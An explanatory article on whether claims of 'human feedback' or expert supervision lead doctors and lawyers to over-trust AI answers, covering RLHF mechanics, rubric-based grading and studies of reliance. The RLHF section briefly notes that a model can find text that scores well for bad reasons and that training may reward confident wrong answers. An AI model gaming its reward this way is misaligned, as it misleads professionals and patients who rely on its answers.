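# Does "human feedback" lead professionals to over-trust AI answers?

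## What "human feedback" means and which answers a person has checked

In artificial intelligence (AI), human feedback means people's ratings, comparisons or corrections of sample outputs, which developers use to train or evaluate a model. The term became widely known with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022. Companies now sell similar assistants to doctors, lawyers and finance professionals, often with a statement that experts trained the product or that people supervise, monitor or review it. Any such statement is a *supervision claim*. Most supervision claims describe how people built or monitor a system, but a busy reader can take them to mean that a person has checked the answer on the screen. Separating these two meanings makes it easier to ask whether professionals do read the claims that way, and whether it makes them check less.

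Suppose a hospital doctor asks an AI assistant whether an 82-year-old patient on a blood thinner needs a lower dose. Four seconds later, the assistant answers that the dose should be reduced because of the patient's age, and links to a drug reference. Ordinarily, the doctor is the first person to read that answer, because a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece) wrote it after the doctor sent the question. People may still have influenced the answer at any of six points.

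### Six kinds of human involvement

When developers say "human feedback", they usually mean the *rating of samples in training*. Months before the doctor typed anything, people read answers that an earlier version of the model had written to other questions, and marked the ones they preferred. Their choices changed how the model answers in general, which had some effect on the paragraph about the blood thinner. None of the raters saw that paragraph, and we can't tell from the phrase "human feedback" whether any of them could have judged a dose.

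*Expert evaluation before release* comes closer to the doctor's concern, because it can measure how often the system is right. Suppose specialists marked its answers to 500 test questions and found 460 correct. The doctor then has a fair estimate of 92%, give or take two or three percentage points, for questions like those in the test. About eight answers in a hundred are wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones. Evaluators examine a particular version of the model, or sometimes several. Anthropic's July 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes alongside a release) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes testing a series of snapshots during training before reaching a verdict on the release candidate. For the risk that this model could help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic ran only automated assessments, reasoning that the model did not go beyond an earlier one. Those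 assessments tested for danger rather than clinical accuracy, but they show that "evaluated" does not always mean a person checked the answers.

Many professional products search a library of *human-edited source material*, such as a drug reference or a collection of court decisions, and the model writes its answer from the passages found. An editor checked those passages before the model wrote its own account of them, so that check doesn't cover the answer. For example, a drug entry might call for a lower dose when a patient meets two of three conditions (high age, low body weight, poor kidney function), and the model might write that age alone is enough. The answer would be wrong even though it had a working link to a sound source. Such an answer contains a *hallucination*, the field's word for an output that states something false or unsupported as fact. Better-known examples are invented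 cases, quotations and references.

Once a product is in use, the provider's staff may read a sample of real answers. These *spot checks after release* are good at finding recurring faults. For example, if one answer in a hundred has a certain fault, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one instance. Spot checks do very little to verify any single answer, because a provider that reads one answer in a thousand leaves the other 999 unread, and staff generally read the sample after the user has acted. Feedback buttons are a less systematic check, in which the customer, rather than the provider's staff, reads the answer. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) mentions feedback sent through thumbs buttons among the user data the company collects.

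*Per-answer review* means that a competent person checks a particular output before the user receives or acts on it. If the provider does this, it can truthfully say that a person checked the answer. Such review is slow and expensive. Nobody at the provider has read an answer that arrives four seconds after a new question, unless the product stores replies that an expert approved earlier. A reviewed answer can still be wrong, because the provider's reviewer may not know details such as the patient's weight, and even careful readers miss things. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which human evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries, even with unlimited time.

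The remaining kind is *checking by the user*, and what it establishes depends on what the user does. Opening the link shows that the source exists, reading the entry shows whether it supports the advice, and looking at the patient's chart shows whether the advice fits the patient. When a brochure uses the phrase *human in the loop*, it means that a person can approve, change or reject an AI output. That person may be the professional reading the brochure, since the phrase doesn't specify who does the checking, when, or how thoroughly.

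### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a model using ratings. Developers train the model to produce answers that a second model, trained to predict human preferences, scores highly. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's account of its InstructGPT models. The paper is old for the field, but it reports in unusual detail how much people contributed.

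OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to teach the model the general form of a helpful reply. They also ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts (the text a user types). Other people had written most of the prompts, so the contractors had to infer what the user wanted. During training, OpenAI prioritized helpfulness, and it asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons between answers, which the paper describes as quite high for such a complex task.

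OpenAI next fitted a *reward model* to these choices. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. The link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at pA/(pA + pB). If one writes each strength as e to the power r, so that r can be any number, and divides the top and bottom of the fraction by the strength of A, the result is:

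P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

In *Lecture 2* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert goes through this derivation and calls the formula "a useful approximation, not a law of nature". Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until it assigns high probabilities to the choices people made. For each pair, the training penalty is −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is small if the reward model ranks the pair as the rater did and large if it reverses the order.

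In the last step developers optimise the language model against the reward model. The language model writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without restraint this goes wrong, because a model can find text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point:

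average of r − β × KL

KL measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. InstructGPT went through this stage with 31,000 prompts that had no human labels. So even in RLHF, a program scores the answers during the reinforcement learning stage. Developers can repeat the process with new comparisons, and OpenAI did collect some on the later models.

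### What the score measures

Suppose two sample answers in the training data are about the blood thinner. Answer A has three tidy sentences saying that age alone justifies a lower dose. Answer B has the correct two-out-of-three rule, but it is buried in a long paragraph. The reward model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater would choose A is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), which is about 1/1.37, or 73 times in 100.

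The 0.73 does not mean that A has a 73% chance of being right, and in the example A is wrong. Scores of 102 and 101 would also give 0.73, because the formula uses only the gap between them, so no particular score marks an answer as correct. Two wrong answers can also have scores one point apart. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives, and that a model can still learn something from a comparison in which every answer is wrong. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong, which raises the separate question of whether the training makes wrong answers more convincing.

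*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling many raters' comparisons produces a single score that depends on which comparisons the developer sampled and how the method combined them, rather than a neutral "human preference". In a simple pool, a cardiologist's view of the dose counts for as much as a layperson's. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observed in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that developers had historically neither released their reward models nor evaluated them rigorously. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to see how well such scores track accuracy.

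Ratings can still make answers more accurate. A rater who knows the two-out-of-three rule will probably prefer answer B, and with enough such raters, the reward model should learn to score correct doses higher. How closely raters' preferences match the truth depends on what they knew and how much time they had, neither of which is clear from the term "human feedback".

### Rated samples and delivered answers

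Suppose a developer has 100,000 rated samples and its product gives a billion answers in a day. People rated the samples earlier, during training, so the ratings cover none of that day's answers. There is one rated sample for every 10,000 answers, but this ratio does not mean that a person has checked one answer in 10,000.

The figures are invented but plausible. InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts in 2022, with four to nine answers each, come to 132,000 to 297,000 ranked answers. By mid-2025, ChatGPT users were sending about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research from Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. That is one ranked answer for every 8,000 to 19,000 messages sent in a day. Later training sets may well be far larger. A developer with a hundred times as many ratings would probably have a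 better-trained model, but still no rater would have read the doctor's paragraph.

Some products are an exception because they show a user two answers and ask which is better. Lambert describes getting such a pair from ChatGPT. The answers being rated are therefore the ones delivered, but the person rating them is the user, who may have come to the product because they did not know the answer.

### What else goes into training in 2025 and 2026

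The recipe above is only part of how developers now make a model. Lambert's RLHF Book calls RLHF "just one piece of post-training", which is everything done to a model after it has learned from bulk text. Post-training also includes instruction tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the result. The program can compare a mathematics answer with a known solution or run tests on code, so neither needs a human rater.

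Even a "preference" label may not come from a person. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, lists ordinary annotators, expert raters, AI feedback and task verifiers as possible sources. Cost explains much of the shift to AI feedback. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. He reports that AI feedback became the default, although leading laboratories still buy human preference data and regard it as a competitive advantage.

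Developers pay domain experts for feedback in fields such as medicine and law, where neither crowd raters nor automatic checks work very well. Lambert names healthcare and law as areas in which developers still need human data. Often the expert writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual formula, in which the reward is the sum of each criterion's weight times the answer's score on it. A pharmacist's rubric for the blood thinner question might give 5 points for stating that two conditions must hold, 3 for naming all three conditions and 2 for advising a kidney test. An answer that does everything except state the two-condition rule gets 5 out of 10. An AI judge or another program usually does the scoring.

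Recent experiments show how little of the grading people can do, even with medical questions. In *Rubricon* (2026), researchers trained a small open model on 1,204 health prompts and tested it on 500 others. The AI model Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored the answers in both stages, using rubrics generated by another AI system for training and rubrics written by experts for the test. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), which also used medical material, researchers chose an AI grader by comparing five candidates with the majority verdict of three stronger AI models on 40 sample answers. The training run in *Autorubric* (2026) used expert-curated criteria for 402 prompts, about seven for each, and the AI judge that applied them cost around $12 in total.

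These research projects do not show how the assistant a doctor uses was trained. Lambert acknowledges that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest commercial models is unknown. A vendor could therefore truthfully say that experts helped train a product even if AI graders did nearly all of the grading. That is not necessarily bad for accuracy, because ten careful criteria from a pharmacist may do more to make doses correct than a thousand votes from people who have never heard of the drug.

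### Terms for trust and reliance

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor who would normally check a drug reference, but doesn't because the AI assistant has already answered, shows automation bias even if the answer is right.

*Over-reliance* means accepting an output that is wrong, as when the doctor accepts that age alone justifies a lower dose and the patient gets too little of the drug. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, as when a lawyer dismisses a correct warning about a filing deadline because chatbots make things up.

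*Calibrated trust* is trust that rises and falls with the system's accuracy on the task at hand. For example, a financial analyst's tool might copy revenue figures from annual reports correctly 99 times in 100 but get one currency conversion in five wrong. An analyst with calibrated trust would glance at the revenue figures and recalculate the conversions.

Automation bias and over-reliance often occur together, but neither implies the other. A doctor who never checks the tool's answers can be lucky and accept no wrong ones. Another can check conscientiously and still accept a wrong answer because the error is subtle or the reference is out of date. Counting the wrong answers people accept measures over-reliance, but researchers also need a record of what those people looked up before they can attribute the result to automation bias. The overall acceptance rate is very weak evidence of either.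 If a tool is right 95 times in 100, a user who accepts everything accepts only five more answers than a flawless checker, but those five are all of the tool's wrong answers.

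## Four views of why professionals over-trust AI answers

People who study or regulate AI tools disagree about why professionals accept the tools' wrong answers and how much this matters. The *wording view* is that supervision claims mislead people into trusting the answers too much. The *other-causes view* is that professionals would skip checks whatever the vendor wrote, because the answers are fluent, time is short and checking takes a lot of work. The *under-use view* is that professionals often lose more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. The *duty view* is that professionals must check their work in any case, so a vendor's wording can't excuse them.

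### Supervision claims mislead people

In In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, the psychologist Markus Langer, with Kevin Baum and Johann Laux, gives the core of the wording view. They ask which of two imaginary hospitals a patient would trust more. Both use the same AI tool, DocBot, to develop treatment plans, but AutoMedica fully automates the plans, while BetterTogether has doctors review them and change them if necessary. A growing number of studies suggest that patients and the public feel more comfortable with AI when a human is involved.

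There are sensible reasons to prefer BetterTogether, since a doctor might catch an error, consider the patient's circumstances, explain the plan or answer for it if it goes wrong. But Langer, Baum and Laux point out that these benefits may be missing. A doctor's approval doesn't make a diagnosis any more accurate, the doctor may be unable to explain DocBot's reasoning, and the hospital may not let the doctor overrule it. Even then, patients may trust the plan more because a doctor approved it.

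They also ask how well doctors who are right for 80% of patients could review a tool that is right for 90%. Suppose that in every 100 plans the doctors fix five of the ten bad ones but spoil nine of the 90 good ones. BetterTogether then gets 86 plans right with their review and AutoMedica gets 90 without it, even though BetterTogether seems safer.

Applied to products for professionals, the argument goes like this:

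1. A statement that experts trained or monitor a product makes readers think of a human presence.
2. People trust AI more when they think a human is involved, even if that human adds nothing to the answer in front of them.
3. People who trust a tool more check it less.
4. Supervision claims therefore lead professionals to accept wrong answers they would otherwise have caught.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) cites a similar, earlier concern from critics of AI regulation that human oversight may merely legitimise imperfect systems.

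This argument is weakest where it generalizes from patients to professionals. A doctor can check a diagnosis, which a patient usually can't, and may know enough about software to discount a brochure. An experiment on labels gives the wording view some support, though again not from professionals. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 American adults to judge the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy, and showed the same comments under different labels. On a five-point scale, the fallacious comments averaged 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance", compared with 2.53 for "AI" and 2.40 with no label. So a mention of a human author made bad arguments look better. However, "AI with human assistance", which is much closer to what vendors claim, scored only 2.59. Participants took it to mean that an AI had the ideas and people refined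 them, which apparently did little to reassure them.

### Over-reliance would happen under any wording

The other-causes view attributes over-trust to what professionals see and how little time they have. The answer is well written, often cites sources and may carry the name of a company the professional has trusted for years. Checking it takes time the tool was supposed to save. Errors may take months to come to light, so experience does little to correct the habit of accepting answers unchecked. Under these conditions, professionals would accept some wrong answers even if they had never heard of human feedback.

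Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people over-relied on an AI assistant without being told it was supervised. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the assistant. The researchers instructed it to argue for the correct answer every time with some participants, and for a wrong answer every time with others. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

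The participants in the first experiment were psychology undergraduates, and the researchers deliberately chose hard questions. In a trial run, students choosing between two options got 47% right, about the same as guessing. Specialists working in their own field should do better, but they often lack quick feedback too. A lawyer, for example, may wait years to learn whether a contract clause holds up.

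The format of an answer can also affect how often people accept errors. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians received radiology cases along with a model's diagnosis. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, physicians followed the model 80% of the time if it listed possible diagnoses and about 31% of the time if it gave its standard answer.

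Citations can mislead even people who read them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone, read an AI answer and judge whether its sources supported it, then answer again. When doctors were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support in the sources, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought a source backed the AI. These numbers are small, and doctors who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support. Still, the doctors had looked at the sources before accepting the AI's error, so failure to check can't be the whole explanation.

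One view is that professionals over-trust AI answers because checking them takes so long. In law, *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that any time a lawyer gains from AI brings a matching need to verify its output, which often leaves little net benefit. Suppose a memo takes five hours by hand. An AI tool drafts it in 20 minutes with 30 citations, and each citation takes eight minutes to check. A lawyer who checks them all spends four hours and 20 minutes and saves 40 minutes. A lawyer who skips the checks saves four hours and 40 minutes, which is an obvious temptation.

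Yuvaraj calls this a hypothesis in the University of Auckland's *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025). Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply from a legal practitioner's standpoint, objects that the paper offers no new empirical evidence and that lawyers adopt AI for the parts of a file where it helps. That seems right, since some outputs are much quicker to check than to produce, but the incentive to skip checks remains wherever checking takes significant time.

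Most people in a survey of general users did not always verify a model's answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports that 38% said they always did, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said never. Some of the selective checkers look only at answers that seem wrong or strange. This saves effort but misses plausible errors, which fluent writing makes harder to notice. Errors can also go unnoticed when work is delegated, because a partner and an associate may each assume that the other is responsible for checking the draft.

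### Too little trust is often the greater loss

Supporters of the under-use view point out that when a tool is more accurate than a professional and only one of them is right, it is usually the tool. Yet experts tend to keep their own answers. They can therefore make more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, and anything that makes them readier to listen may do more good than harm. Human involvement can have this effect. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) found that customers of a German savings bank followed investment advice more often, and did better financially, when they knew a banker had worked on it with an AI.

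The medical evidence for this view is substantial. *Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini) pooled six experiments in which over 300 medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI and then decided again. When the AI disagreed with them, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept the wrong answer nearly twice as often as they corrected it. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues, 2024) studied 125 radiologists, other physicians and trainees reading head scans, and found that rejecting correct advice harmed their diagnoses more than accepting wrong advice did.

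The experiment by Chanda and colleagues shows where the difference comes from. Doctors took the AI's advice 64% of the time when they were wrong and it was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they were right and it was wrong. These rates are nearly equal, but the AI was right in 171 of these 219 cases, so doctors missed 61 chances to correct themselves and gave up a correct answer only 17 times.

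Clinicians also leave good advice unused in real clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 Kenyan facilities where an AI tool commented on clinicians' notes. Experts reviewed the advice attached to 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged it mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918 cases. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573. It is less clear whether this harmed patients, because treatment failed at similar rates whether or not clinicians had the tool. Clinicians may have ignored too much of the advice for it to help, or the advice may have mattered less than the experts thought.

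Telling experts to trust AI more may not be enough to improve their performance. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave 227 radiologists predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them, and their average performance did not improve. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow and then learns that the AI suspects disease may in effect count the shadow twice. In the economists' model, people who give the AI too little weight still do better with it than without it, but double counting can make AI assistance harmful.

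In the experiments by Cabitza's and Chanda's teams, doctors committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. Someone who asks a chatbot first has no answer of their own to defend, so these results may understate over-reliance on the assistants vendors now sell.

### Professionals have a duty to check

According to the duty view, a doctor owes care to the patient and a lawyer owes honesty to the court, and a software vendor can't waive either duty. Professionals have also had ample warning that AI makes things up. A lawyer who files an invented quotation has therefore failed in a duty, whether or not the product page promised "expert-trained" answers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), for example, the Sixth Circuit cited the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 on the risks of AI and held that the duty to verify applies whatever tool a lawyer uses.

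Many professionals accept that they are responsible for their decisions, but this evidently doesn't remove the pressures that lead them to check AI answers too little. Most of the general practice trainees interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said that responsibility for decisions stays with the physician. The trainees also said that fluent answers and a lack of colleagues to ask could lead someone to accept a suggestion without enough checking. Three recalled cases in which there had been a risk that the AI's answer would strongly influence them.

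The main objection to the duty view is that lawyers may not have time to check everything. Thomson Reuters' *From trust but verify to do not trust until verified* recommends mandatory review of all AI-generated work, but says it is unrealistic to expect lawyers to verify every AI assertion by hand at scale. The company sells legal AI, so it has an interest in the answer, but the figures for the five-hour memo suggest that the problem is real. A defender of the duty view can reply that lawyers who don't have time to check a draft shouldn't file it.

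### Where the views are compatible

The duty view is about who is responsible for an error, and it leaves open what caused it. A misleading brochure can cause a lawyer to breach a duty, and the lawyer is still responsible for the breach. A court that sanctions the lawyer therefore has not shown that the brochure was harmless.

The wording and other-causes views can also both be true. Suppose professionals accept 30 of every 100 wrong answers when a product makes no supervision claim, and 36 when it does. Other causes, such as fluency and deadlines, would then explain most of the problem, but better wording could still prevent six of those 36 mistakes. The two views conflict only in their strongest versions, that wording is the main cause and that it makes no difference.

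The under-use view is compatible with both as a description, since the same doctor may dismiss good advice within their specialty and accept bad advice outside it. But it conflicts with the wording view over what to do. A supervision claim with no information about a particular answer would probably make people readier to accept both right and wrong advice. If such a claim raised acceptance of both by ten percentage points in the 219 cases from Chanda's experiment, doctors would correct about 17 more errors and make about five new ones. This would do more good than harm unless following wrong advice is more than three and a half times as harmful as missing right advice, which it might be if the AI recommends a dangerous drug. A more informative signal would still be better, because it could raise acceptance of the right answers alone.

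### Five questions that divide the views

1. Do people infer per-answer review? Researchers could show doctors a product page that mentions physician feedback, followed by an answer, and ask whether a person read that answer before it appeared. If many say yes, the wording view has its most important premise, and it becomes harder to maintain that professionals are on notice. If hardly any do, the other-causes view gains. A weaker wording view could survive, because a mention of people might reassure readers without giving them a false belief.

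2. Does that inference change what they do? Someone can believe that an expert checked the dose and still look it up. A good test would give two groups the same answers, some of them wrong, and show only one group the supervision claim. If that group opens fewer sources and accepts more wrong answers, the wording view gains. If it accepts more right answers and no more wrong ones, the under-use view does. No difference would favour the other-causes view. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, people who saw the "human" and "human with AI assistance" labels finished in about 25 minutes, compared with 28 for everyone else. This hints at less scrutiny, but they were rating comments and had no decision to make.

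3. Does over-reliance appear without any claim? Jones and colleagues have shown that it does, at least on hard general questions, so supervision claims are not necessary for it. How much a claim adds is still open. If professionals rarely accept wrong answers until they see one, the wording view gains, whereas a high rate that barely moves would favour the other-causes view. The same experiment should count the right answers people reject, because the under-use view predicts that these will do more damage.

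4. Does the training itself make errors harder to spot? Researchers could compare a model's answers before and after RLHF, matched for accuracy, and ask professionals to find the mistakes. If they miss more of them after training, the other-causes view gains, because the answers would mislead even readers who had never seen a supervision claim. Human feedback would then contribute to over-reliance through the text itself. If training makes answers more accurate and the remaining errors no harder to find, the under-use view has a better case for encouraging trust.

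5. Would better wording help? A vendor could replace "expert-trained" with "no person has checked this answer". If people then accept fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones, the wording view gains. If nothing changes, the other-causes view does, and if people reject right and wrong answers alike, the under-use view has a warning to point to. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), an experiment with 2,610 people, labels warning that an AI tends to flatter its users slightly lowered trust in it but had little effect on how far people followed its advice. That favours the other-causes view, although a warning about flattery doesn't tell readers that nobody has checked the answer.

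## What users and professionals believe about how answers are checked

Whether people infer that each answer is reviewed depends partly on what they think happens after they send a question. In *Americans Have Mixed Views of AI and an Appetite for Regulation*, a survey by the US think tank Searchlight Institute, 45% of respondents thought a tool like ChatGPT looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. If each person could choose only one option, about two-thirds held one of these beliefs.

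Both beliefs are wrong about the model itself. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle that teaches the public about AI, explains that a language model doesn't store the texts it learned from and can't look up answers in them. Even when a product adds a web search, the answer may not match what the search found.

Either belief would make it plausible that someone had checked an answer beforehand, because answers that already exist can be reviewed. A doctor who thinks the advice about the blood thinner came from a database, like a page of a drug reference, could reasonably suppose that an editor approved it. The doctor could then take a phrase such as "reviewed by physicians" to describe that answer, even if it arrived in four seconds.

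But people can believe that answers come from a database without believing that anyone checks its contents. Many databases hold unchecked material, such as forum posts and customer reviews. Some respondents may also have chosen "database" because it was the closest option to "it searches the internet". The question was about where answers come from, and a person who gets that wrong may still expect the answers to be unreliable.

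### Search engines, ratings and citations

Interviews give a better idea of what people believe. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people recruited at a London university use Microsoft's Copilot assistant to research a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Most participants thought of Copilot as a search engine that summarizes its results, which is fairly close to how it works. They generally thought it chose information by popularity, using the most visited pages or the claims that appeared most often.

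One participant, who came close to describing human feedback, thought that earlier users had marked answers to similar questions as good or bad and that the system had learned from them which answer was popular. Someone who believes this could misread "trained on human feedback" as a promise that other customers liked the answer, without assuming that an expert had reviewed it.

Citations reassured the participants more than the idea that someone had reviewed the answers, and most felt no need to open them. One participant, who was looking up the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, opened a link and found a training course with "thyme" in its name about talking to people in distress. The link raised some doubt, but the participant still thought the advice was correct because it sounded logical.

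A larger survey suggests that most people know AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025 for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Seventy percent said generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% said it never does. An open question about whether people check the results drew 890 usable answers. Of these respondents, about 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always do, and 24% said they check rarely or not at all.

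Some of those who don't check gave reasons that fit the Searchlight result. One said they trusted AI tools because the responses come from existing data on the web, and another said it was because the AI has access to the whole internet. These people didn't check because of what they believed about the source, not because they imagined that someone had reviewed the answers, as the other-causes view would predict. Others said that checking would defeat the purpose of a tool they used to save time.

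People may also feel able to judge an answer by reading it, which would give them less reason to wonder whether anyone else has checked it. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 95.4% of chatbot users surveyed were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate an AI's accuracy, but only about 45% were quite or extremely confident.

### Doctors

In surveys, doctors show some interest in who made a tool. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026. In deciding whether to adopt an AI tool, 88% rated it important that a trusted entity had validated the tool's safety and efficacy and monitored it over time. The association also asked 422 physicians to choose the two kinds of evidence they look for when deciding whether to use a tool. Half chose peer-reviewed literature, 40% chose US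 clinical trials and 24% chose openness about physicians' involvement in developing the product.

When asked about choosing a tool, about a quarter of that group gave weight to something very like a supervision claim. This is sensible, because physicians can make a product better. But a doctor could value physicians' involvement in a tool's development without believing that a physician reads its answers.

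Doctors' reports of their own checking vary widely. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (*Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, 2026) surveyed 126 physicians, nurses and public health specialists at a Romanian hospital in early 2026. The 56 who used AI for clinical documents at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT, estimated that they checked an average of 70.3% of its outputs line by line before putting them in the record. Thirty-six of the 56 had come across an error that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment or safety.

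Users who trusted the tools' accuracy more reported checking less, with a modest correlation of −0.31. This fits the third step of the wording view's argument, but the survey can't show whether the trust or the reduced checking came first. People who seldom check find fewer errors, which could keep their trust high. The missing 30% doesn't necessarily reflect carelessness, since users may have skimmed routine letters and saved their attention for drug doses.

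The figures from Pakistan look much worse. For *The Verification Gap* (2026), Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues recruited 373 medical students, doctors and faculty through social media in May 2026 and asked about their use of AI in academic work. Most (59.2%) said they usually do not verify outputs before using them, and only 1.3% said they verify nearly everything. Asked what they would do if they found one invented reference in an AI-written text, 54.2% said they would delete that reference and keep using the rest.

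The wording may have inflated the 59.2%. The answer combined not verifying with using AI mainly to save time and effort, so some people may have picked it for the second part. Other answers in the same survey also show that "usually do not verify" does not mean "never". Of the 373 respondents, 350 said they had at some point verified AI-generated information and found it wrong, so at least 198 people must have given both answers.

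By contrast, 67% of the medical students and residents in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Medical Training* said they compare AI output with textbooks or other validated sources most of the time or always. Averaging these results would be a mistake because the Romanian 70% is a share of documents, the 67% is a share of people, and the Pakistani survey was about research rather than patients.

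In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, primary care physicians in the United States and the Netherlands described checking answers by relying on their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading the answer, questioning the model further and looking at its sources. One Dutch physician judged whether an answer looked right or weird. Like other selective checking, this would probably miss plausible errors.

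The German general practice trainees in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* described a similar mix. Of the 17 interviewed between March and June 2026, 12 said they compare answers with guidelines or standard references, nine rely on their own expertise, six open the sources the AI provides and six question the AI further. One pointed out that noticing an error requires some knowledge of the subject, which people who ask because they don't know the answer may lack.

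One trainee said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. The researchers grouped this remark with the view, shared by 13 others, that the decision remains with the doctor, which is a weaker commitment than checking every answer. Nine trainees used AI to confirm a judgement they had already formed, so the AI was checking the doctor's reasoning. One of them explained that in a hospital you can call a senior physician, but in general practice you are on your own.

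Three trainees had more confidence in specialized tools than in open ones like ChatGPT, while another three found open models more helpful. One of the first three explained that the AI in Amboss, a medical reference product, uses only Amboss's own sources. No other trainee came as close to the inference that worries supporters of the wording view, since this trainee could have been crediting the AI's answer with checks that editors made on the source. The trainee could equally have made a fair judgement that better sources produce fewer errors.

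All of these are doctors' reports about themselves, and doctors may overstate habits that their profession expects. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) uses records of what doctors did. In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024, 31 doctors used an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the note. The vendor supplied editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed 9% of the words in the median note and left 143 notes (14.9%) unchanged.

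A physician may read a note carefully and still leave it unedited. The physicians also rated 356 drafts and found no faults in 68% of them, so they could have read every word and left far more than 15% unchanged. But 5.3% of the rated drafts contained an error that could have caused serious harm. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of that spread surely comes from writing style, and we can't tell from editing data alone how much comes from vigilance.

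### Lawyers

Lawyers have become more worried about AI's accuracy while using it more. In mid-2026 the legal publisher LexisNexis surveyed 543 UK legal professionals for *Scaling up* and found that 94% had adopted AI. The share concerned about inaccurate or fabricated information had risen from 57% at the beginning of 2024 to 83%. Over the same period, the share who felt more comfortable with AI grounded in legal sources rose from 65% to 81%. LexisNexis sells such AI and benefits from the second result, but the preference is reasonable. LexisNexis' *AI and the redesign of legal work* reports a separate survey of 848 UK legal professionals, who preferred specialist legal platforms for research and formal drafting.

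The mid-2026 survey also asked what lawyers consider when they choose a technology provider, and 39% named human oversight of AI-enabled services. Some may have wanted the vendor's staff to monitor the product, and others may have wanted a product that leaves room for their own review. A Freshfields partner quoted in the report was referring to lawyers' own review, saying that a qualified lawyer "must remain accountable for the work product".

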